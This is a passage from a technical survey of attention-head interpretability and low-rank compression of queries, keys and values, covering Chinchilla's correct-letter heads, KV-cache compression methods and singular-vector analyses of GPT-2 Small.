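That would explain why the queries and keys carried over better. A query and a key only have to match each other, so a code for "second item" can work whatever the second label is. But a value has to raise the logit of one particular token, so the value for E must differ from the value for B. A projection fitted to the values for A to D therefore keeps only the part of E's value that overlaps with theirs.

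The researchers suggest that even with uncompressed values, the correct-letter heads may be unable to promote some other labels at all, because everything a head copies passes through a matrix of rank at most 128. They also found that, even on ordinary prompts, different correct-letter heads read the letter's identity from partly different subspaces of the residual stream.

### The head as pseudocode

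Lieberum and colleagues summed up the head in a short function in the style of Python. At the last token, it does the following.

1. It reads an item number at every position (`item_nums`, the keys).
2. It reads the number of the right item from the last position (`correct_item_num`, the query).
3. It finds the position where the two have the largest dot product.
4. It looks up the token at that position (`token_identities`, the values).
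5. It raises the logit of that token.

As they point out, this is the ordinary attention mechanism with descriptive names for its parts. All the interpretation is in the names, which are only approximately right. The second label's key points in a similar direction for A, B, C, D, for random letters such as V, X, Y, Z, and for 1, 2, 3, 4, but it is shorter for the random letters and shortest for the numbers. The name `item_nums` wrongly suggests that the head would treat all three sets of labels alike. `token_identities` is also too broad for the compressed head, whose values work only for A to D.

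The code also leaves out the softmax. It selects the single best match, whereas the real head spreads its attention. In the tetrahedron illustration, the best match is the same at every length, so the code's output would stay the same while the head's attention falls from over 0.99 to 0.35. The code also doesn't check whether a token is a label. The researchers attribute that check to the mean query and include it in their diagram of the head, but not in the function.

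They expect these details to matter most on odd inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, where long and short keys would compete within one prompt. They conclude that code-like descriptions may be good enough to explain roughly how a circuit fits together, but that a more detailed account probably has to use the linear algebra.

### Answer heads in open models

Later studies have looked for similar heads in models that anyone can download. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with several sets of labels, including Q, Z, R, X and 1, 2, 3, 4. On a synthetic task in which the prompt states an object's colour and the model only has to pick the matching option, most of the models tested handled letters, unusual letters and numbers. So not all models share Chinchilla's difficulty with numbers, and models with far fewer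 than 70 billion parameters can pick the right letter.

Multiplying the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped there, shows how the answer develops. With random letters as labels, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even when none of these was a label in the prompt. They then switched abruptly to the correct labels, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. The middle layers may represent "second option" in much the same way as "B", with later layers translating this into the actual label. That would fit the idea of a list-position feature strongly associated with the letters A to D, although the experiment did not examine queries and keys.

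Patching experiments in Olmo also support this interpretation. When Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the correct answer but kept the labels A to D, layer 24 was decisive, and a single attention head caused the effect. When they kept the answer's position but changed the labels from letters to numbers, layer 29 was decisive instead. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the token at that position.

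Wong and colleagues write that Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) also found evidence, in the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, that models first compute the index of the right option and then look up its symbol. In their own causal test, Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the residual stream that their answer-letter classifier uses, which has at most four dimensions. Patching just after the last option had almost no effect. Patching at the open bracket, where the model has to answer, raised the target letter's logit above its value in the run that supplied the activation. A small subspace can therefore control the answer at that point, although the patch overshot the original run's logit rather than reproducing it.

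New labels are not a problem for some heads because those heads do not use the labels. The select-and-copy heads in *Listening to the Wise Few* match the last token's query with the key at the line break after each option. The paper reports such heads in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and describes the heads as unaffected by the choice of label symbols. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 best heads each picked the right option on at least 98.5 per cent of synthetic questions in four languages. Removing the select-and-copy heads reduced the model's accuracy to nearly chance.

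The same study also tested the keys at the labels. These were almost useless when the prompt contained no worked examples, but some heads did well with them when it contained five. The paper calls the first result consistent with Chinchilla, which is puzzling because Chinchilla's correct-letter heads matched label keys without any examples in the prompt. Different models, or different heads in one model, may rely on different tokens.

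A query can generalise much better than the ones in Chinchilla. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) describe heads whose queries encode a rule for selecting items from a list. The researchers could extract the rule from one prompt and apply it to a different collection, in another format or language. The rule concerns the items' properties and does not depend on how the list is labelled, which may be why it carries over more easily than "the second item, usually called B". In some situations, however, the models evaluated each item as they processed it and stored the result with the item, so the answer was in the keys rather than the query.

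A head can also be essential for answering multiple-choice questions without choosing the answer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head from the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B cut its MMLU score from 60.4 to 23.7 per cent, about what guessing would give, while its score on a set of maths problems fell by only 1.3 points. A first-layer head works directly on the token encodings, so it is very unlikely to identify the right answer. Perhaps it prepares the labels for later heads. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Chinchilla only MLPs write the letter's identity at the labels, and noted that the first attention layer might be an exception, but nobody has shown that the two observations are related.

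None of these studies repeats the Chinchilla compression. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched whole layers and whole heads, *Listening to the Wise Few* scores the options with uncompressed queries and keys, and Wong and colleagues leave attention heads to future work. Sun and colleagues come closest by approximating attention scores with one direction, but the heads they studied handle line breaks rather than labels. The evidence that a compressed query-key subspace partly encodes position in a list therefore comes from a single model, and outside researchers cannot rerun the experiment because Chinchilla is not public.

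## Which directions can be dropped on ordinary text?

Chinchilla's correct-letter heads needed only three dimensions on multiple-choice questions, but they also run on all the other text the model processes. Most of the evidence on how many dimensions heads need in general comes from engineers who compress keys and values to save memory. Lieberum and colleagues used explained variance to choose which directions to keep, but several of these engineers have found it an unreliable way to choose.

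### How 99 per cent of the variance can be useless

Suppose a head's queries and keys have two dimensions and average zero on both. The keys have variances of 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second, and the queries have variances of 0 and 4. A rank-one SVD of the keys keeps only the first axis, which explains 100/101, or 99 per cent, of their variance. But every query is zero on that axis, so all scores become zero and the head spreads its attention evenly over the text.

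Pooling queries and keys before the SVD, as in the Chinchilla study, would not help here. With equal numbers of queries and keys, the first axis still has 20 times the pooled variance of the second (100 against 5). The Chinchilla result withstands this objection only because Lieberum and colleagues also tested their three directions against the full-rank control.

Real heads show milder versions of the problem. *AttSVD* compares two ways of choosing which directions to keep when half of the 64 dimensions are removed from one head of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Choosing them by an SVD of the keys gave a relative score error of 0.141, where 1 would be as bad as setting every score to zero. Taking the queries into account reduced the error to 0.013. The two variance curves fell at a similar rate, so they would not have revealed this difference. On an artificial head built to make the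 keys' largest directions irrelevant to the queries, the errors at four dimensions were 0.976 with the SVD of the keys and 0.267 with the queries taken into account.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the scores

A better rule keeps the directions that contribute most to the scores. The derivation below follows *SAKI-RoPE* (2026), which presents a low-rank method for indexing keys. Let P be the rank-r compression matrix, so the score qᵀk becomes qᵀPk. Let C_q and C_k be the second-moment matrices, the averages of qqᵀ and kkᵀ, which equal the covariances when the vectors have mean zero. C_q^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C_q.

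1. The error on one query and one key is qᵀ(I − P)k, where I is the identity matrix.
2. If queries and keys are independent, the average squared error depends only on their second moments. It equals ‖C_q^½ (I − P) C_k^½‖², where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries.
3. Multiplying out gives ‖M − C_q^½ P C_k^½‖², with M = C_q^½ C_k^½.
4. If C_q and C_k are invertible, the second term can be any matrix of rank r or less. The best choice is therefore the closest such matrix to M, which is the SVD of M cut off after r pieces. Call it M_r.
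5. Solving for P gives P = C_q^(−½) M_r C_k^(−½). The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

In the example, M is diagonal with entries 0 × 10 and 2 × 1. Its singular values are 2 and 0, so the rule keeps the second axis and loses nothing. (C_q has no inverse here because the queries never use the first axis. The derivation still works if one inverts only the part that isn't zero.)

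The best P usually turns each query into r numbers using one set of directions and each key into r numbers using another, rather than projecting both onto the same subspace. The dot product of these two short vectors is the approximate score. So the directions a head can drop may differ between its queries and its keys.

*SAKI-RoPE* subtracts the mean from the keys, which does not change the attention weights, but not from the queries. The mean query may determine much of what a head does on general text, for example by making every position attend to line breaks.

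Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025), in *KQ-SVD*, reach the same rule by a different route. They stack many keys into a matrix K and many queries into a matrix Q, and take the SVD of KQᵀ, the table of scores between every key and every query. They also give the exact price of using the keys alone. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of that table and P_K projects onto the top r directions of the keys, the extra squared error is

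(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) − ‖K P_K Qᵀ‖².

The extra error is the most that r directions could preserve of the squared scores minus what the keys' own directions preserve. In the two-dimensional example, the keys' own directions preserve none of the squared scores, so the extra error equals their full total.

Pairing every query with every key makes the independence assumption true by construction, but the table then includes pairs that never occur in the model, such as a query from one text and a key from another. If a head's queries are correlated with the keys in their own text, the rule may keep the wrong directions. The rule also treats all score errors alike. An error of 1 in the score difference between the two tokens with the most attention can redirect the head's attention, while the same error on a token with almost no attention changes very little.

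### The same scores from different vectors

Explained variance has a deeper problem, which is that two heads can behave identically and have different variance spectra. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every query q by Aq and every key k by (Aᵀ)⁻¹k. The new score is

(Aq)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk,

so no score changes. Rotations are a special case, and they leave the variance spectrum as it was. A general A also stretches and shears, and can reshape the spectrum almost at will. The table applies two such changes to the example.

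| Change | Variance of keys | Variance of queries | SVD of keys keeps | Pooled SVD keeps | Singular values of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 1 | 0 and 4 | First axis | First axis | 2 and 0 |
| Keys ÷ 10, queries × 10 | 1 and 0.01 | 0 and 400 | First axis | Second axis | 2 and 0 |
| On the second axis only, keys × 20, queries ÷ 20 | 100 and 400 | 0 and 0.01 | Second axis | Second axis | 2 and 0 |

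All three heads compute the same attention on every input, but the results of the two variance-based methods differ from row to row. The singular values of M do not change, because their squares are the eigenvalues of C_qC_k. The change of basis turns C_q into A C_q Aᵀ and C_k into (Aᵀ)⁻¹ C_k A⁻¹, so their product becomes A (C_qC_k) A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

The r numbers that the rule assigns to each query and key also stay the same, apart from arbitrary choices such as their signs, because they come from the table of scores. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to interpret plots of compressed queries and keys, because a plot made from the directions of greatest variance partly reflects how training happened to divide the scaling between W_Q and W_K. The share of variance that three directions captured in Chinchilla also partly reflects this division.

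Lesens and colleagues tested the effect of scale on Llama 2 7B by multiplying the keys by a constant and dividing the queries by it, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The pooled SVD did worse as the imbalance between keys and queries grew, and with a constant of 10 its error was almost indistinguishable from that of an SVD on the keys alone. The errors of the other two methods didn't change, as expected from the algebra.

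### Rotary position embeddings

Many current models, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, allow much less freedom in A because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, the model rotates each pair by i times an angle fixed for that pair. The angle differs between pairs, so some rotate quickly with position and others slowly.

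If R_i is the combined rotation at position i, the score between a query at i and a key at j is

(R_i q)ᵀ(R_j k) = qᵀ R_(j−i) k.

Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the tokens.

Suppose we multiply A into W_Q and its inverse transpose into W_K. The model applies its rotations afterwards, so the score becomes qᵀ Aᵀ R_(j−i) (Aᵀ)⁻¹ k. This equals the original score at every distance only if A commutes with all the rotations. Since each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, A cannot mix pairs, and within a pair it can only rotate the pair and scale both coordinates by the same factor. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves A with 128 free parameters, two for each of the 64 pairs, instead of 16,384.

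The rescalings that RoPE still allows are enough to make explained variance unreliable. The second row of the table is a uniform scaling, which RoPE allows. The third row is also allowed if its two axes belong to different pairs, because each pair can have its own scale.

With RoPE, keys can be compressed either before or after the rotation. They tend to have lower rank before it. For example, if every key is (1, 0) in one pair of coordinates before the rotation, one dimension describes them all, but after the rotation, keys from different positions lie around a circle and need two. An earlier method, ShadowKV, compresses keys before the rotation. *AttSVD* compresses the rotated keys because those are the ones that enter the dot product with the queries. This makes its directions harder to interpret, since a direction found in rotated keys mixes a token's identity with its position. *AttSVD*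 describes its directions as "geometric, not semantic" for this reason among others, though on the SmolLM2 head one of them did group "color", "purple" and "green".

### Compressing the memory of a whole model

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, it takes up 6.25 gibibytes at about 32,000 tokens. Halving the number of dimensions in the stored keys and values halves the memory the cache needs.

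Lesens and colleagues compared their score-based rule with the two variance-based ones on four Llama and Mistral models. They fitted the directions to 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, and measured errors on 32 others. All methods kept the same number of dimensions, chosen to lose at most a tenth of the keys' squared length. An SVD of the keys reproduced the keys best and the scores worst. The pooled SVD matched the score-based rule on queries and keys separately, but in all four models the score-based rule was more accurate on the scores and on the attention layer's output. So reconstructing queries and keys well does not guarantee accurate dot products between them.

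*AttSVD* uses a mathematically equivalent rule for keys, but recomputes the directions for each prompt. It multiplies the keys by the square root of the queries' second-moment matrix and then runs an ordinary SVD. For values, which no query multiplies, it weights each token by the total attention it receives, so errors in the values of tokens that receive almost no attention hardly count. On the SmolLM2 head, this weighting cut the error in the head's output from 0.154 to 0.012 at half the dimensions.

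The table shows scores on LongBench, a set of tests with long inputs, when each head keeps 64 of its 128 dimensions.

| Test | No compression | *AttSVD* | Plain SVD of keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, average of nine tasks | 36.7 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine tasks | 51.8 | 51.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TREC (sorting questions by type) | 59.5 | 57.7 | 25.8 |

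Half the dimensions of a typical key and value seem to be dispensable if they are chosen well. Dropping the wrong half can hurt some tasks much more than others, as the last two rows show. Plain SVD lowered Qwen3-8B's trivia score by less than 2 points but its TREC score by more than half.

These results make low rank look better than a test on a single head would. The model reads the whole prompt with uncompressed keys and values, and uses the compressed ones only while it generates its answer, when it still keeps the most recent tokens exact. The directions are also fitted to each prompt separately, so 64 dimensions per prompt could add up to more than 64 over many prompts. A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B gives some support for this. At 60 per cent of the full memory, *AttSVD* averaged 47.8, close to the uncompressed 48.5, while the method of Lesens and colleagues, with directions fitted in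 advance to other text, averaged 45.2. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the choice of directions may not explain the whole gap.

*AttSVD* can also set the number of dimensions automatically, keeping enough to retain a fixed share of the weighted squared length. At a share of 99.7 per cent, it kept about 65 dimensions for Phi-4's keys and about 127 for its values. By default it uses the largest number that any head sharing the store requires, so many heads may need fewer. Three directions were enough for most of Chinchilla's values, probably because those came only from the labels A to D. On ordinary text, values have to distinguish thousands of tokens.

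### Retraining heads with shorter queries and keys

One can also train a smaller head to imitate the original, rather than remove directions from it. In *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with a single 64-dimensional head of LiteLlama, a model with 460 million parameters. They gave the imitations between 4 and 64 dimensions, initialized them from an SVD of the original head's weights, and trained them to reproduce that head's attention weights on a mixture of artificial sequences and Wikipedia text. They conclude that a single head can be compressed effectively, with diminishing returns from extra dimensions.

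They offer a theoretical reason. As long as the scores stay within fixed limits, a query's attention weights respond less to small changes in the scores when the query can attend to more tokens. They prove that for the query at position l, this sensitivity is at most a constant divided by l, so errors from a low-rank approximation should matter less in long texts. But a typical attention weight is itself about 1/l, so a small absolute error may still be large relative to the weight. Their bound on the approximation error also contains the squared size of the whole input, which normally grows with the text and can cancel the benefit. The argument seems weakest for heads like Chinchilla's, which put nearly all their attention on one token out of many.

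Yu and colleagues also compressed queries and keys in eight of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, from 64 dimensions to 16. After one round of training on general text and another on film reviews, the model classified the sentiment of reviews with 93.81 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 91.86 per cent without the first round and 47.48 per cent, about what guessing would give, without the second. That last figure may be weak evidence about the missing dimensions, because the second round also trained the classifier that turns the model's output into a sentiment label.

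If a head retrained with 16 dimensions can do a task, then 16 dimensions are enough for some head to do it, but the original head may have used more dimensions or different ones. Lieberum and colleagues did not change Chinchilla's weights, so their result is less useful for engineering but is stronger evidence about the original head.

### Why values are harder to replace than keys

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that keys and values differ. The researchers used a linear map to predict one head's vectors from those of other heads, mostly in the same layer. With five other heads as input, the map explained 76 per cent of the variance in a typical head's keys on web text. They then stored the keys or values of only half the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and rebuilt the rest from these. Every head kept all its dimensions, so this tests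 overlap between heads rather than rank within one.

The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The uncompressed model scored 75.35 per cent.

| Text used to fit the linear maps | Half of the keys rebuilt | Half of the values rebuilt | Half of both rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.60 | 72.78 | 71.03 |
| Programming problems | 74.60 | 69.21 | 67.77 |
| Psychology questions | 74.22 | 68.61 | 62.31 |

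With maps fitted to the same kind of problem, rebuilding keys cost 0.75 points, rebuilding values 2.57 and rebuilding both 4.32, more than the two separate losses combined. Fitting the maps to unrelated text hardly affected the keys but did further damage to the values. (The paper's summary table gives 36.77, 34.80, 32.47 and 30.04 per cent under the name GSM8K. Those are averages over six maths tests, and they show the same order.)

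The researchers trace the difference to training. They counted how many directions the heads of a layer share in their weight matrices, using versions of another model, OLMo 2, saved at different stages of training. Near the start, heads shared fewer than five. The number then grew fastest for keys, more slowly for queries and hardly at all for values. Their explanation is that heads with overlapping key matrices read much the same information, so a linear map from one to another works on any text, while the values keep information specific to the task.

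This fits the maths results, but it has at least one other possible explanation. An error in a key matters only if it changes the key's dot product with some query and the softmax turns that change into a different attention weight, whereas an error in a value goes straight into the head's output. Keys might therefore tolerate more error even if keys and values were equally predictable. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

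The asymmetry in the maths scores also does not hold on every test. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model scored 45.73 per cent with rebuilt keys and 49.39 with rebuilt values when the maps were fitted to programming, against 58.35 when intact. The gap between keys and values is only six of the 164 problems. But the order also reversed on the average of four tests in computer science, law, health and psychology when the maps were fitted to psychology questions (40.00 for keys, 41.16 for values, 41.68 intact). Values can apparently be replaced about as well as keys when the maps are fitted to text that resembles the test, but less well otherwise.

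### From an average to a single head

If a model keeps its benchmark scores after losing half the dimensions in every head, it didn't need those dimensions for those benchmarks, at least with the other heads in place. This puts an upper bound on how many dimensions the model needs, but it is much weaker evidence about any one head, because another head may be doing the same thing.

Which heads can replace one another depends on the text. *CHAI* (Agarwal, Acun et al., 2024) found groups of heads in LLaMA-7B that attended to nearly the same tokens, with correlations above 0.95 in one of the layers examined. The method sets the number of groups for each layer in advance, but the groupings change from prompt to prompt, so it assigns heads to groups only after processing the first five tokens of each prompt. A head that duplicates another on most text may still behave differently on a particular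 kind of input, and an average over web text would give that difference little weight.

The same is true of directions within a head. Suppose one direction raises or lowers the score by 1 for every query-key pair, and another adds 10 for only one pair in a thousand. The first contributes 1 to the average squared score and the second 0.1, so the score-based rule drops the second. But when the second direction adds 10 to a token's score, it multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 22,000. Multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text, so a subspace fitted to such text could well leave out the three directions that a correct-letter head needs to answer them.

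## What do the singular vectors of a head's weights show?

Several groups take candidate directions from a head's weights, which are the same on every input, and use task data only to find out which candidates matter. Directions fitted to ordinary text may miss what the head does on rare inputs, and those fitted to one task describe only that task. Starting from the weights also means the researchers don't have to guess in advance what a direction represents, as they would if they trained a subspace to match a hypothesis.

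SVD splits the query-key product into rank-one pieces, at most as many as the head has dimensions. Each piece has a strength σ, a query-side direction u and a key-side direction w, so the attention score becomes a sum with one term per piece:

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j = σ₁(u₁ᵀx_i)(w₁ᵀx_j) + σ₂(u₂ᵀx_i)(w₂ᵀx_j) + …

A piece contributes a lot only if the residual stream has a large component along its u at the attending position and along its w at the other position. Similarly, each piece of W_O W_V reads one direction from the attended position and writes another into the stream.

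Unlike explained variance, these pieces do not depend on how training divided the scaling between queries and keys. But an SVD of the weights does not reflect which inputs occur. If the stream rarely has a component along u₁, the first piece has little effect, however large σ₁ is.

### The indirect-object task

Most of this work uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. In the usual test, the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) summarises the mechanism for this task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in 2022. Head 3.0 means head 0 in layer 3, counting both from zero.

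1. Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) use this information to write a signal at the last token.
3. Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the last token to a name and copy it to the output. The inhibition signal enters their queries and turns them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

As in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, the choice reaches the copying head through its query.

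### One mask value per direction

Ahmad and colleagues asked how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for this task and two others. With the biases folded in, each query-key product had 64 directions and each value-output product 65, and the group decomposed the MLPs' matrices as well. They then multiplied each singular value by a mask m_k between 0 and 1. With the model's own weights frozen, they trained all the masks together to minimise

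KL(original output ‖ masked output) + λ Σ m_k.

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions, and the second charges for every direction kept.

Deleting part of what a head writes could push later layers outside their normal range. For the value-output products and the MLPs, the group therefore replaced the dropped part with activations from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered sentence with a different answer. A direction with a mask of 0.3 receives 30 per cent of its normal input and 70 per cent of the corrupted one. The group did not do this for the query-key products. The corrupted prompt is so similar to the original that its scores could replace the real ones, and training would then discard directions that the head needs.

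This substitution lets a mask remove a direction that carries the same information in both prompts without affecting the result, because the corrupted run supplies that information. For example, the strongest value-output direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes "herself", "her" and "she", yet its mask on a pronoun task is almost zero. Its average activation was 0.755 when the answer was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it could not help the model choose between them. The masks keep the directions that distinguish one answer from another, but the model may need many more to produce either answer.

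In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make a later year. The table counts a direction as removed if its mask is 0.01 or less. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models have the same top prediction.

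| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as high behavioural fidelity. That seems fair for the pronouns but generous for the indirect objects, where accuracy fell by nine points and almost a quarter of the top predictions changed. The accuracies have margins of five and seven points, so the true loss could be smaller or larger. If the divergence is in natural logarithms, 0.21 means that the masked model assigns the original's likely next tokens a geometric average of about 81 per cent of the probability the original assigned them.

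The exact match of 0.33 on greater-than is the lowest and the hardest to judge, because any year after 1314 is correct and the two models can give different correct answers. The total probability on valid years would be a better measure.

The masks are a harder test because they restrict every head and MLP at once, so errors can build up from layer to layer, whereas Lieberum and colleagues compressed only a few heads and left the rest of Chinchilla intact. The learned masks also gave a much lower divergence than keeping random directions or those with the largest singular values. The experiment therefore shows that a small, well-chosen set of directions carries most of what these tasks need. It does not show that the model can be compressed without loss, or that each head needs 9 per cent of its directions, because heads from the known mechanism kept several directions each and most others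 kept almost none.

### What the directions in head 9.6 respond to

The masks show which directions matter but not what they represent. To find out, Ahmad and colleagues looked at how single query-key directions score different words. They labeled three of these directions in the name-mover head 9.6.

| Direction | Proposed role | Mask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Detects the start of the text | 0.53 | The first token scores 20 to 25 times as high as later ones |
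| 7th | Separates names from actions | 0.64 | Names average +3.52, words such as "went" and "gave" −4.44 |
| 28th | Marks salient names | 0.97 | "Kevin" scores 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second, "the" scores 0.50 |

The first two names fit their evidence well. The third fits less well, because "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin", and "to" scored 1.93. The third direction has the highest mask of the three.

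None of the three directions explains how the head selects between "Mary" and the first "John", since both are names and both are first mentions. In the sentence "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the 7th direction gave "Jerry" 2.87, almost the same as the 2.78 it gave the first "Mary". These directions can explain why the head attends to names, but something else must make it attend more to the correct one.

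The group found a direction in head 10.0, the 20th, that may make the choice between the two names. It scores the indirect object higher than the other name on 54 to 59 per cent of prompts. They compare this with the model's success rate, but the full model was right 79 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50 per cent.

A direction can also fit its description without being needed. In head 9.1, on the greater-than task, the 26th direction gave its highest score to the crucial year token on 90.9 per cent of prompts, but its mask was 0.00003. Other directions in the head pick out the same token, and the penalty discourages keeping duplicates. So a mask near zero means that the model doesn't need the direction when it has the others, but the original head may still use it.

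All this evidence comes from observing scores. The strongest causal test instead changes what heads write. On the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of the value-output directions associated with gender with the averages for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5 per cent of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7 per cent of "she" predictions into "he". Doubling the directions' strength as well raised these figures to 100 and 67 per cent, and at five times the strength both were 100 per cent. The directions clearly influence the pronoun, but the near-perfect control that the paper emphasises required much larger changes than substituting the opposite gender's natural average.

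### Tracing a head's input to earlier heads

Learned masks average over a whole dataset. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) instead identifies the pieces that produce a single score, when a head puts more than half its attention on one token. The method treats the largest set of pieces with a sum of zero or less as noise and keeps the rest. For example, if six pieces contribute 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, for a score of 14, the last four add up to zero, so the method keeps only the first two.

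In GPT-2 Small, this usually left 20 or fewer of the 64 pieces, and often two or three. The number depended on what the head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one piece, and the inhibition head 8.6 used about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head that must detect any repeated word. The important pieces were not always those with the largest singular values. Scores were also sparse on ordinary text.

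The surviving directions can show where a head's input comes from. Nearly all earlier heads add at least a little to any later head's query or key. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions, they found so many apparent contributors to the name movers that they couldn't see the known mechanism. When they measured contributions only along the surviving directions, inhibition head 8.6 stood out in the input to both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared in the input to 9.9.

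The researchers built a map of connections by working backwards from the three name movers on 256 prompts. About half the heads on its most frequent connections belonged to the mechanism Wang and colleagues had described (a precision of 0.52), and the map recovered 69 per cent of that mechanism. The remaining heads could be false alarms or real participants that the earlier work had missed. The researchers tested connections by changing the relevant part of a head's output. Removing it usually made the model worse at the task, and adding it a second time made the model better. These changes typically altered the length of the residual stream by less than 1 per cent.

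One weakness is that a piece adding 5 to the scores on both "Mary" and "John" looks important for the score on "Mary", even though it doesn't change the difference between the two. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by using the attention weight after the softmax. The method pairs every earlier component with every singular direction, ranks the pairs by their effect on that weight, and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pairs form the trace. For GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, this cut the average number of connections from 639 to 154, and most of the signals used a single direction.

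The method yields thousands of signals, too many to interpret by hand. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the passages where it was strongest, then had a language model judge whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. The descriptions passed this test for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, and Franco and colleagues say it separates signal from noise rather than measuring how good a description is. At least a third of the signals in GPT-2 Small, and over two thirds in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, therefore have no adequate short description.

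They also found the mechanism changes with the prompt. GPT-2 Small used different signals depending on which name came first, while Pythia was more sensitive to the wording. When they translated the task into other languages, many of the same heads took part, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A mask trained on a mixture of prompts may therefore combine directions that the model rarely uses together.

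### Finding the channels without running the model

Merullo and colleagues looked for the connection between inhibition heads and name movers in the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for this purpose. If B is the value-output product of an earlier head and A is the query-key product of a later one, the score is

‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (The order and transposes depend on whether the signal enters the query or the key.) A high score means that the later head reads from the directions in which the earlier one writes.

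For whole heads in GPT-2 Small, the composition score was too noisy to reliably distinguish pairs known to interact from random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split the earlier head in each pair into its rank-one pieces and scored each piece separately. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces when paired with name mover 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two.

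The group deleted these pieces from the weights to check whether they mattered. They measured head 9.9's attention to the indirect object, "Mary", minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the top piece of one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though deleting the top piece of head 7.3 had little effect.

A second experiment showed what one of these pieces encodes. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along a single singular direction and varied its length and sign. At one extreme, head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other it avoided the second. Since the vector came from the weights and contained nothing about "Mary" or "John", the signal must encode a position rather than a name. This is much stronger evidence for a label than a list of high-scoring words. Merullo and colleagues also describe a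 three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that indexes the items of a longer list, and report that the model has trouble recalling items when the subspace has to index too many. This subspace resembles the list-position code that Lieberum and colleagues suspected in Chinchilla.

The method did not work in the case Merullo and colleagues tested where an earlier head feeds a later head's keys; they found no comparable low-rank channel there. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, attribute the noise in the composition score to the score's dependence on large singular values. They ignore singular values and measure how much two heads' whole 64-dimensional subspaces overlap. If the subspaces share some perpendicular axes and do not otherwise overlap, the result is the number of shared axes.

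This showed known connections in GPT-2 Small more clearly than the original score did, including some between previous-token heads and the keys of later heads. It worked less well for values, where only one of the 20 strongest connections joined two heads with known roles. Merullo and colleagues improved the score by isolating single directions, and Yamagiwa and colleagues improved it by counting all directions equally. Both changes stop a few large singular values from dominating the score, which suggests that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to what heads pass to one another.

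### When do singular vectors match features?

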